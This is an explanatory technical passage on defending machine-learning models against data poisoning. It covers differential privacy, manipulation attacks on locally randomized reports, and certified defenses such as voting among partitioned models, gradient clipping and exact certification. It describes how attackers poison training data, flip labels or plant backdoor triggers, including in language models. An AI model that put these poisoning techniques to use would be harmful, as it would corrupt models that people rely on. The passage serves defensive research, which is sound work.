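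Suppose the record has 10,000 tosses, with 5,000 heads and 5,000 tails, and the attacker can alter 100 of them. A learner who always predicts the more common side will be wrong every time, because the attacker can give either side a majority.

Now suppose the learner predicts heads with odds of e^(0.001(H − T)) to 1, where H and T are the numbers of heads and tails. If H and T start equal, an attacker who alters 100 tosses can raise H − T to at most 200. This raises the probability of predicting heads, and therefore the chance of a wrong prediction, from 50% to 55%, not 100%. The disadvantage is that the learner sometimes predicts the less common side even without an attack.

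This rule is an example of the *exponential mechanism*, a standard method in differential privacy that makes options with worse scores exponentially less likely to be chosen. Chornomaz and colleagues use the same idea to choose among prediction rules. They prove that the extra error is at most about √(dη), ignoring logarithmic factors, where d measures how flexible the set of rules is. No learner can do substantially better in general. A learner can be designed to keep this guarantee even if the attacker sees its random numbers before altering the data.

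### Turning private estimators into robust ones, and back

A differentially private estimator is also robust to a few changes in its data. Suppose an estimator with ε = 1 has a one-in-a-million chance of missing the true value by more than α. After nine changes, group privacy limits that chance to about 0.8%. In general, k changes can multiply the probability of failure by at most e^(kε).

The other direction is harder because privacy must hold for every possible dataset, while a robust estimator only has to work on data from a suitable population. Independently of each other, Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2023), in *From Robustness to Privacy and Back*, and Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*, developed essentially the same general method:

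1. For each possible answer t, find the smallest number of items one would have to change to make the robust estimator return a value close to t.
2. Choose an answer at random, giving t a weight of e^(−ε/2 · that number).

Changing one item changes each of these numbers by at most 1, so it changes each weight by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). The total of the weights also changes by at most this factor, so the probability of any answer changes by a factor of at most e^ε, which makes the method ε-differentially private.

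For example, suppose 1,000 boiling times follow a bell curve around 4 minutes with a standard deviation of 1 minute. Moving their median to 4.1 minutes takes about 40 changes, because about 4% of the values lie between 4 and 4.1. With ε = 1, an answer near 4.1 has e^(−20) times the weight of one near 4. The method is accurate because moving a robust estimator far from the truth takes many changes.

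The possible answers must lie in a known, finite range. Otherwise, changing about half of the boiling times could move the median to any distant number. Each of these infinitely many numbers would have a tiny weight, but their total weight would be infinite.

Asi and colleagues calculate how robust the original estimator has to be. If answers lie within a distance B of zero, the estimator must withstand changes to a share

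η = 2(ln(B/α₀ + 1) + ln(1/β))/(nε)

of the data, where α₀ is the precision with which the method treats answers as equal and β is the robust estimator's probability of failure. For 10,000 boiling times, B = 60 minutes, α₀ = 0.01 minutes, β = 1% and ε = 1, this is 27 items, or 0.27%. The private estimator's error is then at most four times the robust estimator's guaranteed error, with probability at least 98%.

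These results make private and robust estimation nearly equivalent for a single number. Asi and colleagues prove that the smallest achievable errors are the same up to constant factors when

η ≈ log(n)/(nε)

The number being estimated must have a known range, and both estimators must have a very small probability of failure, such as 1/n or a higher power of 1/n. The result also assumes that ε is much larger than log(n)/n and that the error without privacy or poison isn't extremely small. When the answer is a list of d numbers, the two estimators' errors may differ by a factor of about d.

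The plain average shows where this exchange rate comes from. Laplace noise exceeds R · ln(n)/(nε) with probability 1/n, and an attacker who controls a share ln(n)/(nε) of the data can move the average by the same amount. For 10,000 star ratings and ε = 1, that amount is about 0.004 stars, and the attacker's share is about nine ratings. With a million ratings, the share is about 14 ratings. At a fixed ε, the exchange rate therefore protects against a number of fakes that grows slowly with n, not a fixed share of the data.

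Group privacy alone guarantees protection against poisoning of a fixed share of the data only if the estimator almost never fails on clean data. With ε = 1, withstanding 100 changes requires a failure probability below about e^(−100). Hopkins and colleagues note that most fast private estimators don't meet this kind of requirement.

The general method is also slow, because it has to check every way of altering the data. Hopkins and colleagues found fast versions for some problems, including estimating the mean of a bell curve in many dimensions. They also remove the need for a known range by using a weaker form of privacy, which allows the probability of an outcome to exceed the usual limit by a small amount δ. But then, for every dataset and not just typical ones, the robust estimator must either be stable or return no answer. *Differential privacy and robust statistics in high dimensions*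 (Liu, Kong and Oh, 2021) takes a related approach, using resilience to show that one item has little effect on a trimmed mean.

The conversion can also require more data than necessary. Hopkins and colleagues show that when only the largest error in any coordinate matters, a more detailed analysis of the same method can greatly reduce the number of items needed in high dimensions.

### When people randomize their own answers

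So far, the shop has held the true ratings and added noise once. If buyers don't trust the shop, their phones can randomize each answer before sending it. This is called *local differential privacy*, and Google and Apple have used it to collect data from users.

Suppose the shop asks 1,000 buyers whether they would recommend the kettle. Under *randomized response*, each phone sends the true answer with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and the opposite answer otherwise. For ε = 1, it sends the true answer 73% of the time.

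The random answers pull the share of yes reports toward one half. If the true share is p, the expected share of yes reports is

½ + (p − ½) · (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1)

To correct for this, the shop multiplies the distance from one half by (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1). For ε = 1, each yes report counts as 1.58 instead of 1, and each no report as −0.58 instead of 0. The gap between a yes and a no grows from 1 to 2.16, so an attacker who replaces k reports can move the estimate 2.16 times as far.

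| Privacy | True answers sent | Range of a corrected report | Largest shift from 20 fake reports | Standard deviation of the added noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1 | 2 points | 0 |
| ε = 1 | 73% | 2.16 | 4.3 points | 3.0 points |
| ε = 0.1 | 52% | 20.0 | 40 points | 32 points |

The shifts and noise are in percentage points. If the shop instead held the true answers and added Laplace noise to their average, the noise for ε = 1 would have a standard deviation of only 0.14 points, and 20 fakes could still move the result by only 2 points.

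Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019) prove in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* that a better correction can't avoid this problem. In any method where people send their reports without seeing anyone else's, an attacker can cause an error proportional to (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1) · k/n with at least a small fixed probability, unless the method is already inaccurate without an attack.

The argument compares two cases. In the first, buyers are evenly split, and an attacker makes 20 randomly chosen phones out of 1,000 report yes, so 51% of the reports are yes on average. In the second, there is no attacker and 70% of buyers would recommend the kettle. With ε = 0.1, this also produces 51% yes reports on average, so the shop can't reliably tell the two cases apart. The argument also covers other methods, because any private way of reporting a yes-or-no answer is equivalent to randomized response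 followed by further processing.

The attack becomes stronger when there are more possible answers. If each person reports one word from a dictionary of d words, Cheu and colleagues show that the attacker can distort the estimated word frequencies by about k√d/(εn), ignoring logarithmic factors. For 10,000 words and ε = 1, controlling roughly 1% of the phones could be enough to make the estimates useless. Some popular methods allow even more distortion, about kd/(εn). The best known methods limit the damage by reducing each report to a single bit.

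The attacker gains this extra power by skipping the randomization. Someone who types a false answer into an honest app gains nothing from the correction, because the app randomizes the false answer like any other. Twenty such people can move the estimate by at most 2 points on average, whatever ε is.

This explains an apparently contradictory result in *On robustness and local differential privacy* (Li, Berrett and Yu, 2022), which assumes that the data are corrupted before randomization. In the estimation problems it studies, including means and medians, the best achievable error is, up to constant factors, the larger of the error from privacy alone and the error from contamination alone. Stronger privacy therefore increases the noise but doesn't make the false data more damaging.

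Which result applies depends on whether the attacker controls what the phone sends. A seller can exploit the correction by writing a program that sends reports directly, but not by paying people to give false answers in the official app. Cheu and colleagues therefore recommend checking that each device runs the correct software, or using cryptography to get the accuracy of a trusted curator without giving anyone the raw answers.

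## Can the same bound certify a trained model?

The bound can't certify trained models in general, because a trained model isn't an average of its data. One extra item can change a model's parameters, which changes how the model learns from every later item, and nothing limits the total effect in advance. The bound applies only if training or prediction includes an average of bounded values. Researchers have added such an average by taking a vote among separately trained models, and by limiting how much each item can contribute to a training step. Both approaches can produce a *certificate*, a proof that no attack up to a certain size can change a particular prediction.

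### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Suppose we split a set of training images into 250 parts by a fixed rule, train one model on each part, and classify a new image by a vote among the 250 models. Adding or removing one training image changes only one part, so it affects only one model and changes at most one vote.

Suppose 160 models vote for "cat", 60 for "dog" and the other 30 for other animals. The attacker's best plan is to turn votes for "cat" into votes for "dog", and each such change reduces the lead by 2. After 49 edits the lead is still at least 100 − 98 = 2, so no 49 edits can change the prediction. Fifty edits might produce a tie at 110 votes each. In general, if the leading class has V₁ votes and the runner-up has V₂, k edits can't change the prediction when

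V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1

This is the bound for replacements, applied to votes instead of data. If a vote for "cat" counts as 1, a vote for "dog" as −1 and any other vote as 0, the average is 0.4 and the range is 2. Bringing the average down to zero takes at least 0.4 · 250/2 = 50 replaced votes. The average is over the 250 models, so more training data helps only if it makes the models agree more often or lets us train more of them.

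Levine and Feizi (2020) introduced this method in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. The rule that assigns an item to a part must depend only on the item itself, so they add up an image's pixel values, divide by the number of parts, and use the remainder to choose the part. If they had assigned images by their position in a list, one insertion at the top could have moved all the other images to different parts. They also sort the images in each part and fix the random numbers that training uses, so that a model changes only if its part changes.

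A replacement still counts as two edits, because the old image and the new one may belong to different parts. The 49 edits therefore cover only 24 replacements.

Even if the training data are already poisoned, the same procedure would have made the same prediction from the clean data, as long as the two datasets are within 49 edits of each other. The certificate also covers backdoors, as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes, because the models vote separately on an image that contains a trigger. But a vote among M models cannot certify more than M/2 edits. Ruling out an attack like the 250 poisoned documents described earlier would take at least 500 language models, each trained on a separate part of the text.

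### What more models cost

Levine and Feizi tested the method with small image-recognition networks on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs of ten kinds of objects and animals (CIFAR-10), and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The table's last column gives the largest number of edits for which predictions on at least half of the test images were both correct and certified.

| Dataset | Training images | Models | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Edits tolerated |
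|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Using more models raises the ceiling of M/2 but leaves each model with less data. The 3,000 digit models learned from about 20 images each and were right only half the time, yet their vote was right for 93% of the test images. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs are harder, going from 50 models to 250 reduced both the accuracy and the number of edits tolerated. Even with 50 models, the vote tolerated only nine edits, or 0.018% of the training images.

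These figures are calculated as if the attacker could choose a new set of edits for every test image. An attacker limited to nine edits in total might need different ones for each image, and would then do less damage than the table indicates.

The trade-off may be unavoidable. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs m clean items to predict reliably, no method can withstand more than about N/m poisoned items among N. Splitting the data into N/m parts gives a limit of the same order. If the conjecture is true, voting is the best possible defense up to a constant factor, provided the models learn as efficiently as possible. Within that factor, *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gets larger certificates by using each item to train several models.

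Attacks that change only labels are easier to withstand, because all the models can learn visual features from the full set of images without labels, and each then needs only a few labels of its own. Using this approach, Levine and Feizi's vote among 1,000 models classified 89.0% of CIFAR-10 images correctly and tolerated 392 label changes.

### Certificates since 2025

The rule for votes assumes that one edit can change any model's vote. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues drop this assumption for label changes in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026). They calculate how many labels an attacker must change to switch each model's vote to each of the other classes, then find the smallest total number of changes that overturns the result. If every "cat" model in the earlier example needed five changes, overturning the vote would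 take about 250 changes instead of 50.

On CIFAR-10, ten models trained with a strong penalty against fitting individual labels too closely tolerated a median of 219 label changes, while 1,000 models of the same kind tolerated 173, so a large number of models isn't always necessary. Levine and Feizi's 1,000 models had already reached a higher median of 392 in 2020, even though their median included images that the vote got wrong.

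*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) applies voting to text. The models vote on each token using the tokens before it. If no k edits can change the first token, the edits also leave the text used to choose the second token unchanged, so the guarantee can continue until a vote is too close. In models trained on human preferences, the guarantee lasted for eight tokens.

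For many purposes, ruling out a particular harmful output is enough. In the vote among 250 models, the runner-up needs 51 edits to win outright, but an answer that no model chose needs 81. With this weaker guarantee, Ghitu and Wicker certified an AI agent's choice of software tools against changes to up to 0.5% of the dataset. In tests with backdoor attacks, voting reduced the attacks' success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. However, every model has to run for every token, and Ghitu and Wicker describe the resulting delay as an open problem.

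In *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025) avoid training many models by starting with an existing one such as CLIP, which represents images and written descriptions as points in the same space. To classify a new image, they combine its distance from each class's name with a trimmed mean of its distances from a few labeled examples of that class. Lai, Xue and colleagues can calculate the most that a few fake examples can shift the trimmed mean.

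On the Tiered-ImageNet dataset, the method certified correct predictions for 92% of test images when an attacker could poison three examples. An earlier method that also used trimmed means, but not the class names, reached 70%. Certifying five images takes less than a second. The guarantee covers only the labeled examples, not the much larger dataset used to train CLIP.

### Limiting each training step

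Neural networks usually learn in small steps. A training item's *gradient* is a list of numbers that shows how changing each parameter would change the model's error on that item. At each step, the program averages the gradients of a batch of B items and uses the average to adjust the parameters.

A poisoned item can have an enormous gradient, just as a form without limits can receive an enormous boiling time. Clipping solves this problem too, and private training also relies on it. If we shorten every gradient longer than c to length c, the gradients all lie in a ball of diameter 2c. By the bound for vectors, replacing k items in the batch moves the average gradient by at most

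2ck/B

For c = 1, B = 1,000 and k = 5, the poison can shift the average gradient by at most 0.01. The program multiplies the average gradient by a learning rate α before changing the parameters, so if α = 0.1, the poison can shift the parameters by at most 0.001 in one step.

We can't simply multiply this by the number of steps. After one poisoned step the parameters are slightly different, so even the clean items have different gradients in the next step. Suppose that changing the parameters by some distance changes the average clean gradient by at most L times that distance. If the poisoned and clean parameters are a distance Δ apart before a step, then afterwards they are at most

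(1 + αL)Δ + 2αck/B

apart. With L = 1 and five poisoned items in every batch, the limit after 50 steps is about 1.16, while adding up the separate steps would give only 0.05.

The shift doesn't always compound like this. Suppose the error, as a function of the parameters, curves upward by at least μ in every direction, as it does in some simple models. If the learning rate is small enough and clipping leaves the clean gradients unchanged, each step also pulls the poisoned and clean parameters together, multiplying the distance between them by at most 1 − αμ, so the limit never exceeds 2ck/(Bμ), however long training lasts. In the example with μ = 1, this is 0.01. Honest network traffic limited the shift in a similar way in Kloft and Laskov's analysis.

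*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proves a lasting limit of this kind for a method that trains language models on pairs of answers with the better one marked. In the simplified models it analyzes, swapping the two answers changes that pair's gradient by a fixed amount that can be calculated before training. If an attacker may have swapped up to K pairs, the paper's defense drops the K pairs with the largest change. This limits the damage from any remaining swaps, but it also discards honest data, and the guarantee is weak when the curvature is small.

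### Following the shift through training

Most neural networks don't have upward curvature in every direction. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, instead calculate how far poison could have moved a particular network during training. They keep a lower and an upper limit for every parameter, which are equal at the start. At each step they:

1. Calculate the lowest and highest gradient that each clean item could have, given the current limits on the parameters.
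2. Clip every number in the gradients to between −κ and κ.
3. Find the highest possible average for each parameter by replacing the k smallest numbers with κ, and the lowest by replacing the k largest with −κ.
4. Use these averages to update the limits on the parameters.

Step 3 is the worst-case replacement attack on an average of bounded values. After training, the limits on the parameters imply limits on the network's outputs. If the predicted class has the highest score everywhere within those limits, the prediction is certified.

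The limits can be much wider than the range any real attack could reach. The method finds the worst case for each parameter separately, though a single attack might not be able to cause all these worst cases at once. It also allows for k poisoned items in every batch. The limits on a parameter never move closer together, so the method can't benefit from the pull of curvature.

The method is fast, though, and usually less than doubles the training time. For label changes on MNIST, the calculation took a few seconds, compared with about 20 hours for a vote among 3,000 models. But the vote gave stronger guarantees in every case Sosnin and colleagues tested, and they had to reduce each image to 32 numbers before their method gave useful results.

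Another test used a small network that classifies retinal scans. Its last layer was given extra training on batches of 6,000 scans, half of them from a potentially poisoned source. When 600 scans per batch could have wrong labels, the guaranteed accuracy was no higher than the network's accuracy before the extra training. A further test used a network that steers a car, but retrained only its final layers. Both networks are far smaller than a modern language model.

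### Exact answers for small models

The limits are much tighter if we describe every possible poisoned training run in a single optimization problem. Sosnin and colleagues tested both methods on a model with ten parameters and 128 training points, one of which could have a changed label. The widths of the limits on all the parameters added up to 339.7 with the step-by-step method, which took about two seconds, and 15.3 with the single optimization problem, which took 54 minutes.

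*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) extends the problem to include the model's predictions on test items. Yes-or-no variables represent which training items the attacker changes, and equations describe every training step. A solver searches for the most damaging attack while lowering a proven upper limit on the damage. The answer is exact when the damage from the best attack found reaches that limit, and the limit is still valid if time runs out first.

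They used models with a single linear layer and between 80 and 320 training points, and gave the solver one hour. With 100 points, the solver found the exact answer only for up to five label changes. There are about 75 million ways to choose five points from 100, and 1.2 billion ways to choose six. On such small datasets, the faster methods could not guarantee any accuracy above 0%.

### Why exact answers are hard

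A linear classifier multiplies each feature of an item by a weight, adds up the results, and predicts the positive or negative class from the sign of the total. Suppose an attacker wants a certain test item to get a certain label, and changes training labels until some linear classifier fits all the altered data and gives the test item that label. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* that finding the smallest number of changes needed is NP-complete.

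Their proof starts from a problem already known to be hard. In a graph, which is a set of points joined by lines, what is the smallest set of points that touches every line? They turn the graph into training data with one feature for each point and one extra feature:

- Each point becomes a negative item that has only that point's feature.
- Each line becomes a positive item that has the features of both its ends and the extra feature.
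- The test item has only the extra feature, and the attacker wants it to be negative.

The test item becomes negative only if the extra feature has a negative weight. The item for a line can then stay positive only if at least one of its ends has a positive weight, which requires changing that end's label. Changing the line's own label instead also takes one change, so it never reduces the total. The minimum number of label changes is therefore the size of the smallest set of points that touches every line, which is two for a triangle.

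The argument works if the classifier adds no constant to the total. The published sketch allows a constant, and a negative one can make an attack possible without any label changes. An easy repair is to add many copies of a positive item with no features, which prevents the constant from being negative.

In practice, Gupta and colleagues calculate lower and upper limits on the number of changes. For the lower limit, they divide the data into small groups, solve the problem exactly for each group, and add up the answers. This works because a classifier that fits all the altered data also fits each group. For the upper limit, they add many copies of the test item with the attacker's label, train a classifier, and count how many of the original labels it gets wrong.

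The tests covered 15 datasets with up to 80,136 items, and computing each limit took less than four minutes per test item on average. In one dataset, changing two labels was enough to get a handwritten 0 classified as a 4. For the largest dataset, a set of census records, the lower limit averaged 87 changes and the upper limit averaged 2,542.

### When the model is a weighted vote of its labels

For one kind of model, Mohgaonkar and colleagues can find the exact number of label changes quickly. An infinitely wide neural network can be equivalent to a *support vector machine*, which predicts from a weighted sum of the training labels, with each label written as 1 or −1. An item's weight is its similarity to the test item multiplied by its importance. The importance normally depends on all the labels, but with a strong enough penalty on fitting them closely, every item has the same importance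 whatever the labels are. The prediction is then the sign of

similarity₁ · label₁ + similarity₂ · label₂ + …

Flipping a label changes this sum by twice the similarity, so the attacker should start with the labels that contribute most to the current prediction. If the contributions are 3, 3, 2, 1 and −1, the sum is 8. Flipping the first label reduces it to 2, and also flipping the second reduces it to −4, so the attacker needs exactly two flips to change the prediction. Sorting the labels by contribution works here for the same reason that sorting finds the worst deletions from a mean.

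For a single model of this kind, trained on all of CIFAR-10, some correct predictions were certified against 1,000 label changes, or 2% of the data. Levine and Feizi's vote among 1,000 models couldn't certify any prediction against more than 500. The stronger penalty can reduce accuracy, though Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that accuracy remained competitive. Their model was simple, with one linear hidden layer on top of features that another network had learned from trusted, unlabeled images.

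The certificate is exact only for an infinitely wide network. If the narrowest layer has w units, the network's output can differ from the support vector machine's by an amount proportional to ln(w)/√w.
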